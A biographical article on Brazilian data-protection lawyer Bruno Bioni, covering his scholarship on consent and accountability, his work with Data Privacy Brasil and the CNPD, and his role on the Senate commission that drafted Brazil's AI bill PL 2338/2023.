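# Bruno Bioni: Brazilian data-protection lawyer and co-founder of Data Privacy Brasil

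## Legal education and the books on consent and accountability

Bruno Ricardo Bioni is a Brazilian lawyer and scholar of personal-data protection who co-founded Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation for training, research and advocacy. His career matters to AI law because in 2022 he sat on the commission of jurists whose draft became Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023. By then he had spent at least eight years working on what the law can do for people when others hold data about them and use it to make decisions.

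Most of that work concerns the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), Brazil's general data-protection law of 2018. Earlier privacy rules were scattered across laws on consumers, credit records, public information and the internet. The judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the preface to one of Bioni's books, calls the LGPD the first Brazilian law to treat the subject systematically (Cueva (2022), in *Prefácio*). Under the LGPD, anyone who collects, stores, shares or otherwise processes personal data needs a legal ground. Consent is listed first, but Pereira (2025) points out that no ground ranks above the others. The law is enforced by the ANPD, a federal body that began as an authority and is now an agency. In May 2020, as Cueva recounts, the Supreme Court recognised data protection as a separate fundamental right and suspended a measure that ordered phone companies to give customers'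 identifying details to the national statistics institute. In the lead opinion, the lack of a regulator was a further cause for concern. The ANPD was not established until the end of that year.

Bioni earned a first law degree in 2011 from FMU, a private university centre in São Paulo, then a master's in 2016 and a doctorate in 2021 from the University of São Paulo (USP). These dates appear on *Bruno Ricardo Bioni*, a page that FAPESP, São Paulo's state research foundation, draws from Lattes, the national database of academic CVs. According to Data Privacy Brasil, the master's was in civil law and the doctorate in commercial law.

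Bioni's early research was narrower than his books. *O direito ao esquecimento* (2014), an abstract of his FAPESP-funded master's research under Cíntia Rosa Pereira de Lima, examines the right to be forgotten, a person's claim to stop the circulation of old information about them. He concluded that Brazilian law could already accommodate such a right, as control over the context and lifetime of information. He also held that courts must weigh it case by case against the right to inform, considering first whether the information is true and useful to the public. The dissertation he finished in 2016 covered the broader subject of informational self-determination, a person's control over the flow of their own data.

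Bioni worked as a legal adviser at NIC.br, the Brazilian Network Information Center, while he was a doctoral student, according to *Bruno Bioni*, a profile from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He was a study visitor at the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators coordinate, and at the Council of Europe's data-protection unit. He was also a visiting researcher at the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society. CPDP's conference biography, *Bruno Bioni*, lists these visits and professorships at ESPM and IDP's São Paulo school.

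### Consent and its limits

In *Xeque-Mate* (2015), a guide for a USP research group to the three data-protection bills then before Congress, Bioni says lawmakers relied on consent because they had no better option. A complete list of permitted and forbidden uses of data was too hard to write, in his account, so they left the decision to each individual. (The cover says July 2015, but the text follows the bills into May 2016.) When the Justice Ministry put its draft bill online, consent drew 336 of the 1,856 public comments, more than any other topic.

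Statutes attach various adjectives to consent, and Bioni ranked them by how much of a part each gives the individual. "Informed" is the minimum, since nobody can control a flow of data they don't know about. "Free" adds the absence of coercion, which makes an employee's consent to an employer suspect. Consent for a determined purpose rules out open-ended permission. "Unambiguous" consent can still be tacit if the context makes it plain. For example, a customer who banks online can expect the bank to use the data against fraud as well as for transfers. Specific and express consent ranks highest, because it requires a deliberate act for each precisely described use. The LGPD's general definition, which Pereira gives as free, informed and unambiguous, falls around the middle of this scale.

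A hypothetical free map app might collect users' location, contacts and voice, use them to target advertising, and pass them to "commercial partners". The only button is *accept*, and the app will not open until the user presses it. Users who press it have formally consented, but they cannot realistically judge what will happen to their data, and they cannot refuse any of these practices without losing the map.

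These two failures are the core of Bioni's best-known book, *Proteção de Dados Pessoais: a função e os limites do consentimento* ("the function and limits of consent"), which grew out of his master's dissertation. Mecabô (2021) sets out the evidence in *Proteção de dados pessoais*, a review in a civil-law journal. Because their rationality is bounded, people cannot process everything relevant to the choice, and they give more weight to the service they get now than to a privacy harm that may come later. In one survey that Bioni cites, 69% of respondents would let internet providers collect their data for a one-dollar discount. In another, nearly 70% did not know that they had agreed to join a marketing mailing list.

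The second figure is the stronger of the two, because people who don't know they consented can't have weighed the trade, while someone who sells their data for a dollar may just not mind very much. Bioni also draws on research from the University of Pennsylvania that offers a third reading, which is that people are resigned to the trade because they see no way to change its terms. Some people who refuse are tracked anyway. In *Formas de consentimento e Proteção a direitos fundamentais de liberdade*, a slide deck from his master's years, he pointed to the "evercookie", a tracker that comes back after the user deletes it, as an example of technology built to get around people's choices.

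Bioni would supplement consent partly by making the choice a real one. In the 2015 guide he asked for granular consent, which would let the user of the map app decide which data it collects, for which uses, for how long and how often, and whether third parties get any of it. He also wanted data to be portable, like mobile phone numbers, so that users could take it to a more careful competitor, with the companies bearing the cost and trouble of the move. Software could also help. A protocol called P3P, for instance, was meant to let a browser compare a site's privacy policy with the user's stored preferences, so that users didn't have to read the policy.

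The other half of the programme takes some decisions away from the individual. In *Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, the first edition of the consent book, Bioni (2019) drew on the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that a flow of data is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Location data flows appropriately when a map app uses it for directions, but not when a health insurer gets it, even if the user clicked to agree. Bioni also pointed to hard limits already in Brazil's 2014 internet statute, the Marco Civil da Internet, such as the secrecy of private communications. He called the whole programme "informational dirigisme", meaning that the law steers the flow of data in advance instead of leaving a judge to repair an unfair bargain afterwards, as contract law would.

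The two halves are in tension, because giving more choices to people who are already overloaded adds to their load. Automation was supposed to solve this, but Bioni's slides record that Do Not Track, a browser signal for refusing tracking, had stalled in a dispute over whether industry or the law should impose it. In the third edition of *Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, Bioni (2021) added a section on research from Bochum about cookie notices, under a heading about users' choices continuing to go astray even after the EU's data-protection regulation. This is evidence against relying on the first half.

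Mecabô likes the book, with one mild complaint. Bioni explains consumer data through a town where ice-cream sellers adjust their flavours to the ratings customers leave on a board, and Mecabô finds that this oversimplifies how companies map consumers. Pereira raises a more serious question, though about consent in general and not in reply to Bioni. Pereira asks whether consent safeguards the right to data protection or legitimises what the state and the market were going to do anyway. If it legitimises those practices, a better consent screen makes them look more legitimate. The hard limits in the second half of Bioni's programme survive this objection because users cannot waive them by consenting, but granular consent is more vulnerable to it.

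Bioni's emphasis shifted away from consent over these years. In the guide he insisted that consent must stay the general rule. He called "legitimate interests", the ground that lets a company process data without fresh consent, a chameleon that could displace that rule unless the law required transparency, a right to object and audits by the regulator. Congress then passed a law that put the two grounds on the same level. By 2021 he was devoting a long section of the book to a four-step test for balancing a company's legitimate interest against people's rights, and he had changed the final heading from "informational dirigisme" to the claim that self-determination goes far beyond consent. He still saw a role for consent, though a smaller one, and he and Maria Luciano wrote the chapter on consent as a process in the *Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a treatise on the field.

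In the guide, Bioni also answered companies that claimed to hold only device numbers, not personal data. He argued that a company can profile people, or subject them to automated decisions, without knowing their names. He cited a report that Apple computer users had been shown more expensive offers because they were assumed to have more money. He therefore wanted the law to regulate processing by its effects on people, whether or not the data identifies them, and noted that only one of the three bills did this for behavioural profiles.

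### Accountability

A law based on effects requires someone to explain them, and the user of the map app cannot. Under the principle of accountability, whoever processes data must take effective protective measures and be able to demonstrate them. In the LGPD it is called *responsabilização e prestação de contas*, roughly "taking responsibility and rendering accounts". Bioni's second book, *Regulação e proteção de dados pessoais* (2022), is about this principle. He finished the text in June 2022, four months after the Senate's president appointed the commission of jurists.

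Bioni traces the word "accountability" through three settings and finds a different meaning in each. In the fair-information principles that came out of the US welfare department, it meant more responsible practice inside organisations. In the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, it became a way for countries with different rules to keep data flowing between them. In successive drafts of the LGPD, it came to mean discretion, as lawmakers left more decisions to the companies and public bodies that process data. A principle that sounds like a burden on companies therefore also gave them room to organise themselves.

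He accepts that discretion as a fact of the field. Regulators know far less about the processing than the processors do, so detailed top-down rules never had much scope. But he adds that whoever has the power to decide about a flow of data must account for it, and that the more discretion they have, the more accountable they must be. This applies first to the company in charge of the data, but also to the contractors who process it on the company's behalf, the bodies that certify others, the trade associations that write codes of conduct, and the ANPD.

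Suppose the company behind the map app wants to reuse old location records to sell advertising, and relies on its legitimate interest instead of asking users again. In Bioni's view, it has exercised a discretionary power. It must be able to show how it balanced its own interest against the users' rights, and an impact report should set out the risks it saw and what it did about them. The users can object, as can the ANPD and any other regulator whose remit covers part of the case. A wider public includes privacy campaigners, who can name and shame the company, and groups that bring collective claims. Bioni calls these audiences the micro and macro "public forum". He insists that judging an account is a dialogue in which the company may have to change what it does, and he therefore ends by describing a move from informational self-determination to "co-deliberation".

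The book's test case is Brazil's fight against spam, with CGI.br, the country's internet governance steering committee, as the forum. CERT.br, the national computer-security response team, first produced evidence of the damage spam was doing, and Bioni describes the effect on the telephone operators as checkmate. Senior managers and lawyers then took over from the engineers. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, provided both legal reassurance and the threat of enforcement, and the federal consumer-protection department represented consumers' interests.

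The spam case study is a good example of accounts that had consequences, though it may be an unusually favorable one. Spam leaves measurable traces and has few defenders, and the forum could produce its own evidence. Someone turned down by a credit model has none of these advantages. Bioni had also advised NIC.br, which carries out CGI.br's decisions. His inside knowledge gives the case study its detail, but it is also a reason to want a second case from somewhere else.

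A common worry about accountability is that it becomes paperwork, with the company writing an assessment, filing it and carrying on as before. Bioni recognises this danger. He describes accountability as a vaccine against the "pathology" of a system in which regulators mostly supervise companies' own rule-making, and asks what the dose should be. His answer depends on the forum. The duty has force where someone outside the company can read the account and dispute it effectively. Otherwise, the paperwork objection seems right to methodical sceptics and is hard to rebut from the spam case alone.

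Bioni also argues that accountability should be precautionary and act before harm occurs, with lawsuits for damages secondary. He had already extended this idea beyond data protection. A collection of articles he published in 2022 includes one on the precautionary principle in AI regulation.

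## Data Privacy Brasil and the public advisory posts

Bioni has done much of his work outside the university in the kind of public forum that his theory of accountability depends on. He co-founded Data Privacy Brasil, which trains professionals in data protection and campaigns on the law, and he has advised Brazil's data-protection regulator, its electoral court and the G20.

### The school and the association

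Data Privacy Brasil opened as a training school in 2018, the year Congress passed the LGPD. A non-profit research association followed in 2020. Its director, Rafael Zanatta, founded the association with Bioni and Renato Leite Monteiro, according to his IAPP profile. Zanatta came from Idec, a consumer-defence institute, where he had run the digital rights programme and led early privacy class actions.

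Data Privacy Brasil gives two dates for the integration of its school and its association. Its website gives 2026, while its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a submission on the AI bill, gives 2023. The most likely explanation is that the two began working as one in 2023 and merged formally three years later. Mariana Rielli became co-executive director in July 2023, which would fit a change in how the organisation was run. Two years later, the official list of the regulator's advisory council still named Bioni as the delegate of "Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa", the association's separate name.

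By its own count, the organisation has trained more than 6,000 professionals. It has also run courses for the ANPD, other government institutions and the justice system. It also does research and lobbies. In June 2026, for example, it wrote to Aliel Machado, the rapporteur of a bill on digital markets, asking for closer ties between the bill and the LGPD and more room for public participation. Coutinho (2026) reported in *Data Privacy Brasil maior integração do PL de Mercados Digitais* that the bill was already on an urgent track and waiting for a floor vote.

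Data Privacy Brasil gets its funding from services (courses, certificates and consulting) and philanthropic grants. It also works with Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria and the Aapti Institute in India to run the Datafication and Democracy Fund, which makes grants to organisations in the Global South.

Data Privacy Brasil's position gives it a reason to go easy on its customers. This conflict of interest does not seem to have become a public controversy. The most obvious case is the regulator, the ANPD. Data Privacy Brasil has trained it, lobbies it, and has had a seat on the council that advises it.

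Independent reviewers assess donations to the organisation above 200,000 reais, and it can turn a gift down. An internal committee also reviews conflicts between the association's interests and its employees' outside projects. These rules are sensible, but as the website summarises them, they cover donors and staff and leave out income from selling training, which is the source of this conflict. By Bioni's own standard, someone outside the organisation should be able to examine that income too.

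Bioni, Rielli and Zanatta were still the three directors in June 2026. By August, Zanatta was the only executive director and Bioni chaired the Members' Council. The change probably came in July, when Rielli's time as co-director ended and two new people joined the separate advisory board. Rielli also moved to the Members' Council, so two of its four members had been running the organisation until the change. The leadership changed less than it appears from the new titles.

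### A council that could not call its own meetings

The National Data Protection Council (CNPD) advises the ANPD. The president of the Republic appoints its 23 members, who come from government, Congress, judicial bodies, civil society, science, unions and business. The council can propose guidelines, carry out studies, hold hearings and suggest action to the regulator, but it cannot order anything. One of its main duties under the LGPD is to supply material for a national data-protection policy, a plan for putting the law into practice across the state and society.

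Bioni took a civil-society seat on the CNPD in August 2021, after the association nominated him. *Nota Pública do conselheiro Bruno Brioni sobre o CNPD 2021-2023* (Bioni, 2023) is the fullest account of that first term. He wrote it partly to win a second term, so it is not neutral, but he acknowledges that the council got little done.

The council first met in November 2021, but its members could not agree on the draft rules proposed by the Casa Civil, the president's chief-of-staff office. Bioni and Ana Paula Bialer, who represented business, then led about six informal meetings over three months to write another draft. Most members supported the new version, but the council's leadership accepted only part of it.

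Under the final rules, members could put items on the agenda, which the first draft had not allowed, and the council could hear outside experts. Bioni also wanted a simple majority of members to be able to call a meeting, but the council's president alone kept that power. He had asked for a chapter on transparency too, with public consultations and meetings broadcast online, but the final rules included none of this.

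The first of these defeats later left the council unable to meet. When the federal government changed, the new administration was slow to name its members of the council, including the council's president, and nobody else could call a meeting. The council did not meet from December 2022 and was still idle when Bioni wrote his account in June 2023. He estimated that his two-year term had given him about nine months of work.

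He used some of those months to oppose changing the LGPD through amendments to a provisional measure (a presidential decree that Congress must then vote on). The measure, issued in 2022, made the ANPD more independent, but legislators attached amendments that would have rewritten parts of the LGPD itself. Bioni put the matter on the council's agenda and helped draft a public note in which the council asked Congress to limit the measure to the regulator's structure and leave the substance of the law to an ordinary bill, with proper debate.

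The ANPD was preparing a statement on which legal grounds allow companies and public bodies to process children's data. Bioni and several colleagues, including the jurist Danilo Doneda, first argued that the council was not ready to take a position. Bioni pressed it to use its new power to hear experts, and it heard two with different views. He recorded his dissent when most members then concluded that every ground in the LGPD was available, including legitimate interests, which he had distrusted since his 2015 guide.

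He also failed to become coordinator of a working group, and joined the one on education as an ordinary member. There he wrote a technical note urging the ANPD to use a public fund for collective rights to pay for education and research on data protection, which he argued would strengthen civil society's role. The idea is reasonable, but Data Privacy Brasil is the kind of organisation that could have applied for the money.

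### The second term

Bioni kept his seat on the next council. The ANPD finished its shortlists on 28 July 2023, and President Lula made the appointments on 25 June 2024, according to the CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025).

Bioni set out his plans in Data Privacy Brasil's *Recondução ao CNPD 2024-2026* (2024), where he also thanked 30 organisations for their support. They included the public defenders of four states, the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the Future of Privacy Forum in the United States, and his organisation's partners in the grant fund, Paradigm Initiative and Aapti. He wanted two public consultations on the national policy, first on its themes and later on its text, and planned to reopen the argument about the internal rules. He complained that public bodies were reconciling the LGPD with the freedom-of-information law inconsistently, which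 widened the information gap between citizens and the state. Because the council had been almost entirely white, he promised that he and Data Privacy Brasil would back a Black candidate for the following term.

The second council got much more done. Its six working groups held about 60 meetings between October 2024 and January 2025, and in June 2025 the council gave the ANPD more than 800 pages of material for the national policy. The working group on freedom of information recommended, among other things, more public participation before officials restrict transparency, according to a presentation that Data Privacy Brasil (2025) put online. This recommendation is close to Bioni's programme, though that does not show that he wrote it.

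The council approved updated internal rules in 2024, then set up a seventh group to revise them again. The group presented its proposals in June 2025, with the argument that began in Bioni's first months still going almost four years later. At the same meeting, the members voted unanimously to oppose a bill that would exempt churches and political parties from some LGPD duties. They also backed a national data-protection day on 17 July, a date Bioni had campaigned for in his first term. It is the birthday of Doneda, who died during that term.

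It is unclear when, or whether, Bioni's membership ended. Civil-society members serve for two years, so his term would have ended around the end of June 2026. He attended the council's November 2025 meeting as a full member, according to the minutes (CNPD, *Ata da 6ª Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Consultivo*, 2025). On 25 June 2026, two years after the appointments, the council agreed to send the ANPD its members' suggestions for the regulator's 2027–2028 agenda. The CNPD (2026) lists contributions from seven members, but none from Bioni. In August, Data Privacy Brasil's website still described him as a current member. Either the site was out of date or he was staying on until the president named a successor.

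Bioni applied his own principle to himself in the 2023 account, which he called a *prestação de contas*, a phrase from the LGPD's term for accountability. Data Privacy Brasil made it part of a series that continued into the second term. These essays give other civil-society groups something concrete to dispute. The council's rules did not require that much when he wrote the first one.

### A draft for the national policy

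By 2026, the ANPD was still preparing the national policy that Bioni had twice put at the top of his programme. In June, Data Privacy Brasil published *Proposta Política Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2026), which set out some of the text it wanted in the policy. The proposal is a good example of how the organisation combines research with lobbying.

The team spent six months on it. They mapped 39 existing national policies, on subjects from the environment to the internet of things, to see how each one set goals, divided responsibilities and checked results. The Alana Institute, a children's-rights organisation that also sat on the CNPD, supplied data on these policies. The researchers drew on more than four meetings with civil-society groups and interviewed Marcelo Sodré, a scholar of Brazil's consumer-protection system who had worked on earlier national policies. They then tested a draft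 in an internal workshop.

The result combined commentary with draft articles that the government could copy. Under the proposals, people could withdraw consent without running into obstructive design. They could also contest automated decisions that seriously affect them and ask for a human to step in. Companies and public bodies would have to offer free contact channels online, by phone and in person, and people could take the matter to the ANPD if they got a poor answer or none. The contact channels would probably help ordinary people most, because a right to object is of little use to someone who cannot find out where to send the objection.

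Another draft article makes precaution a guideline of the policy. The team describes precaution as a continuous and participatory way of managing risk, and says that uncertainty alone is no reason to stop processing data. They cite a 2019 chapter by Bioni and Maria Luciano on whether data-protection laws are the entry point for the precautionary principle in AI regulation. Bioni was therefore already considering data-protection law as a route to AI rules three years before the Senate appointment.

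The draft would also have the federal government support training programmes for public- and private-sector professionals. As with Bioni's note on the collective-rights fund, the case for this may be sound, but it comes from an organisation that provides such training.

Bioni's own role was mostly indirect. He was one of the three directors, and his doctoral thesis was one of two works that guided the research on data protection. He is not among the eleven colleagues the team thanks for contributing to the workshop. The proposal arrived late. According to the ANPD, its legal office had already found on 26 May that the process was in order and that the board could decide on the preliminary material for the policy. By then the ANPD had also had the CNPD's material for a year, so Bioni's time on the council is a more plausible source of influence over the policy than his organisation's draft.

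### The electoral court and the G20

In late 2023 Bioni joined a study committee at the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. The committee studied digital integrity and transparency on internet platforms. His MIT Sloan Management Review biography describes it as an advisory group on AI, data protection and misinformation, so his expertise in data protection had evidently taken him into a debate about AI and elections. Data Privacy Brasil lists the post but does not say what he did there, so it is better evidence of his standing than of his influence on the court.

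Bioni's third post was with an international body, Think20 (T20), which brings together think tanks to make non-binding recommendations to the G20 governments. During Brazil's G20 presidency in 2024, he represented Data Privacy Brasil in the T20 and co-chaired its task force on inclusive digital transformation. That September, several of the G20's "engagement groups", the outside bodies that include the T20, signed the São Luís Declaration on AI.

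It is unclear how much of the declaration Bioni wrote, if any. His organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, cited it in a 2025 submission on the AI bill to support its proposed definitions of data governance, as one of several texts that stress data justice and digital sovereignty. This may be the main practical value of a post like the T20 one, because lobbyists can present the recommendations to members of Congress as an international position even though they are not binding.

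Bioni also joined an international panel that MIT Sloan Management Review asked whether organisations were doing enough to expand their management of AI risks, and he said they were not. In his view, public scrutiny drives companies to manage risk in food safety and the environment, but outsiders still know far too little about AI for that to work. He also warned that risk management without democratic participation could end in technocracy.

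## The Senate commission of jurists and the AI bill

In early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it and wanted a single text to replace them. Senator Styvenson Valentim had introduced 5.051/2019 and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had introduced 872/2021, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's bill, 21/2020, was much further along because the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had passed it in September 2021 under an urgent procedure. It needed only the Senate's approval to go to the president for signature.

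Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who chaired the commission of jurists, reviewed the objections to Bismarck's bill in a June 2022 speech, recorded in Senado Federal's *Reunião 09/06/2022* (2022). The bill consisted mostly of principles, which critics found too vague to apply to real cases. It favoured self-regulation and had no outright bans. It also did not specify in advance which uses of AI were high-risk, on the theory that later laws, regulators and the industries themselves would keep up with the technology better.

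The most disputed part was the liability rule, which normally required proof of fault. Someone denied a loan because of a biased credit model would have had to prove that the bank or the developer did something wrong, without being able to inspect the system.

Bismarck came to the commission's first meeting and defended his approach. He said he had deliberately written a law of principles that did not try to foresee everything, because he wanted Brazil to gain patents, university research and wealth from AI. That is a fair argument for leaving details open, but the liability rule settled the question from the start by giving the victim the harder task.

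### Eighteen jurists and 120 days

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission on 17 February 2022. It had 18 members. Cueva chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report. Cueva named all the members in his handover speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

Data protection was a central part of the work of at least four of the commission's 18 members: Bioni, Mendes, Danilo Doneda and Miriam Wimmer. Wimmer worked at the ANPD, and Cueva introduced her as its representative. Several other members had also written on data protection or practised in the field. The commission also drew members from consumer law, constitutional law and the Senate's staff.

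The commission first met in public on 30 March. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) includes a full transcript of the meeting, at which each member had about three minutes to speak. Bioni talked mostly about procedure. He pointed out that two of the three stages in the work plan were for listening to others, and called this a sign of humility about a complex subject. He wanted the planned international seminar to draw on the Global South as well as the North, so that Brazil could look at models suited to its own social and economic conditions. He said the aim was to get the most from AI's "positive externalities" and limit the negative ones.

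Bioni was among the commission members who advocated linking AI law to data protection, but he did not mention the LGPD that day. Several of his colleagues did, and they disagreed somewhat about what to learn from it. Wimmer wanted the AI law to protect and reinforce the concepts that the LGPD had established. Claudia Lima Marques, a consumer lawyer, also wanted to build on its principles. Doneda was more cautious. He said that Brazil had debated data protection for years before it legislated, and that by then the concepts and tools were fairly settled. Those for AI were not, so he saw a danger in treating an AI law as simply the next in the series.

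### The hearings

The commission held more than 20 hours of panels over four days in April and May, 12 panels in total. Its members proposed speakers. Bioni sat on the commission, and his organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had a speaker on three of the panels: Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes on risk and precaution, and his co-founders Renato Leite Monteiro (who was also at Twitter) on rights and Rafael Zanatta on supervision. It is unclear who proposed them. The commission also heard from Google, Meta, the banks' federation and the national confederation of industry.

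One of the main questions was how to separate harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones. Fabro Steibel of the Institute for Technology and Society, a research group in Rio de Janeiro, recommended a graded scale like the one the EU was then discussing, with some uses banned and others encouraged. But he thought Brazil would have to decide for itself which uses belonged in each category, according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 28/04/2022* (2022). Facial recognition by the police, for instance, carries different risks in a country with Brazil's history of racism.

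Industry also liked the graded approach, provided that a system's purpose determined its risk. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, who spoke for P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, compared a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm with one on a city street. In Senado Federal's *Reunião 29/04/2022* (2022), he also asked for a central body to set basic rules and coordinate the regulators of each sector, and praised the LGPD for defining its penalties clearly. The data-protection lawyers wanted some of the same regulatory arrangements.

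The strongest case for individual rights came from Brazil's emergency aid during the pandemic. Jamila Venturini, of the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, described research by InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, on how the government used an algorithm to decide who would get the money. There was no human review or administrative appeal, so people who were wrongly refused had to go to overloaded courts. Many of the errors came from ordinary problems such as out-of-date records, and a right to have an official review the decision would have been cheaper for everyone than going to court.

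The commission devoted a panel to liability on 13 May, which Bioni attended online. In Senado Federal's *Reunião 13/05/2022* (2022), the civil lawyer Anderson Schreiber argued that Brazil's Civil Code already makes people whose activities are unusually risky pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were at fault. He also thought that choosing one rule for all of AI would be a mistake, like choosing one rule for every technique in medicine. Caitlin Mulholland, another civil lawyer, wanted liability without fault to be the general rule, because fault may be impossible to find when a system is opaque.

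Some of the guests worried about the speed of the process. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist, said at the first hearing that other governments were moving slowly and that Brazil's pace was concerning. According to Senado Federal's *Reunião 12/05/2022* (2022), Venturini asked for a longer timetable and for more people to take part. The members largely agreed. Cueva had called 120 days very short, and under the original plan the commission would have finished on 12 August.

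In response, the Senate gave the commission another 120 days, announcing the extension on 9 June and formally granting it in July. This addressed only half of Venturini's request. Evidence gathering ended with the seminar that opened on 9 June, and the commission spent the extra months drafting. The public had been able to comment on a list of themes but not on a draft, because none existed yet.

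The extension did not change the membership either. Juliano Maranhão, one of the 18 members, had said at the first meeting that the subject was essentially interdisciplinary and that computer scientists, engineers and social scientists would enrich the discussion at the hearings. They did so as guests with 15 minutes each, and lawyers made the choices afterwards. This is easier to defend for a law about legal rights than for one that must also define an AI system and specify how to test it.

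The commission also received 102 written contributions from civil society, government bodies, universities, companies and individuals. On 18 May it set up five subgroups, and Bioni became one of the five coordinators. The topics were concepts and principles; rights and governance; risk and algorithmic impact assessment; innovation; and supervision. Cueva's speech lists the coordinators and the topics separately, without matching them. If both lists are in the same order, Bioni led the group on innovation.

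### Bioni's question at the seminar

The international seminar took place on 9 and 10 June and had seven panels. The panel on data protection and AI opened the second day. Wimmer and Mendes moderated it, and Bioni sat beside Wimmer.

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, of the Future of Privacy Forum, argued there that data-protection law had been about automated decisions from the beginning, since lawmakers wrote it in response to computerised records. She had helped study more than 70 cases under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, and found that regulators and courts were already using it against facial recognition in schools and automated screening of job applicants.

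One of her examples also showed a limit of this approach. In Hungary, a company used software that purportedly detected emotions in recorded customer calls, so that staff could call back the angriest customers first. The data-protection authority fined the company 650,000 euros, but the software's maker faced no consequences. Data-protection law mostly binds whoever processes the data, so it may not apply to the maker of a system.

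The other speakers found more gaps. Teki Akuetteh, the first head of Ghana's data-protection commission, pointed out that AI systems use a great deal of data that is not personal. Alessandro Mantelero, of the Polytechnic University of Turin, warned against treating an assessment of AI's effects on human rights as just another data-protection assessment. Mendes then asked whether classic principles, such as using data only for a stated purpose, could still work for AI. Zanfir-Fortuna thought they could, with additions, while Mantelero was very sceptical about relying on them alone.

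Bioni chaired the next panel, on risk-based regulation, with Mendes as co-moderator. His most substantial contribution in Senado Federal's *Reunião 10/06/2022* (2022) was a question to the speakers. He said critics of risk-based rules had made the same complaint about environmental law, then data protection, and now the AI proposals. They thought such rules left too much to the discretion of the regulated companies and could become a formality with little real protection. He asked how a law could avoid this without becoming so prescriptive that it amounted to command and control, or so vague that it amounted to pure self-regulation.

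Bioni's book on accountability deals with this problem, and here he raised it with people who had to solve it for AI. Eike Gräf, from the European Commission, answered that in the EU's proposal the legislator decides which uses are high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the strict rules by declaring its own product safe. Pam Dixon, of the World Privacy Forum, thought self-regulation did not work and wanted controls before a system reaches the market. Courtney Lang, who represented technology companies, saw the risk-based approach as a way to spare most systems from strict rules.

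Bioni did not say which answer he preferred, as is usual for a moderator. His question is better evidence of what worried him than of what he wanted in the draft.

### What the draft contained

The Senate's legislative advisers surveyed AI rules in more than 30 OECD countries for the commission. The commission approved its text on 1 December 2022 and delivered it to the Senate that month. Cueva said the draft had three pillars: rights for people affected by AI systems, categories of risk, and governance.

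Under the LGPD, an applicant turned down by a credit model can already ask for a review of a fully automated decision and for the criteria behind it, though the bank may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD can audit the system for discrimination. But the LGPD does not generally prohibit such decisions, as Zanfir-Fortuna had told the seminar, and it does not require a human to carry out the review. The draft would have entitled the applicant to know beforehand that an AI system was involved, get an explanation, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

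The draft's risk tiers have no close counterpart in the LGPD and draw more on the EU's approach. The draft banned a few uses as an excessive risk, such as social scoring by the state. It classed others as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and medical diagnosis, and imposed heavier duties on them. Suppliers would make the first assessment of their own systems' risk, which left companies some of the discretion that Bioni had asked about, but the regulator could overrule them.

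For high-risk systems, the draft required an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the system may affect people's rights and how to reduce the harm. The LGPD has an impact report for personal data, which Zanfir-Fortuna had called simpler than the European version. The AI assessment differs in that its conclusions would be public, apart from trade secrets. Someone outside the company could read them and object, as Bioni's theory of accountability requires. But Venturini and Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had also asked for published assessments at the hearings.

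On liability, the commission replaced the Chamber's rule with two rules. Whoever supplied or operated a high-risk system would be liable for the harm it caused, without proof of fault. For other systems, the law would presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. The LGPD goes partway towards the second rule by allowing a judge to shift the burden of proof to the company that processed the data.

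The draft also covered the supplier that makes a system and the operator that uses it, calling both "AI agents". The LGPD has a similar pair of "processing agents", but neither is necessarily the maker of the software. Under the draft, the firm that made the Hungarian emotion detector would have had duties of its own.

Supervision was the least finished part of the draft, which left the government to choose the regulator. The maximum fine followed the LGPD's figures of 2% of revenue and 50 million reais per violation.

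The draft's 12 principles include self-determination, accountability and precaution, which Bioni had written about for years. This shows at most that he helped to write a text that agreed with his published views, because Cueva did not credit any member with a particular clause and each principle had other supporters. Accountability was already in the LGPD. Cueva had criticised the Chamber's bill for ignoring precaution, and Mulholland had relied on the same principle when she discussed liability.

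### From the draft to the Chamber

Pacheco introduced the draft in 2023 as his own bill, PL 2338/2023. That August the Senate agreed to set up a temporary committee on AI, which considered the bill together with earlier ones. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), an agenda from June 2024, still lists Bismarck's bill.

The committee's chair, Carlos Viana, postponed a vote planned for July 2024. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented another version of the bill on 28 November, which he said balanced fundamental rights with the conditions for developing the technology. Gomes had opened the commission's first meeting in Pacheco's place.

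Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) shows that the committee took up the bill on 5 December. The bill had attracted almost 200 amendments, and Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that the party blocs reached an agreement before the committee approved it without a roll call. The full Senate approved it on 10 December. The approved text kept the structure of rights and graded risk. According to Vilela, it banned both weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and systems that predict crimes.

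The Senate also filled the gap that the commission had left in supervision by adding a national system of AI governance, the SIA. Regulators would keep authority over their own sectors, and the ANPD, the data-protection regulator, would coordinate them. Camargo's manufacturers had asked for a similar division of responsibilities in 2022, though without naming the ANPD. Choosing the ANPD created an institutional link with the LGPD, since the same body would enforce the data law and coordinate the AI system.

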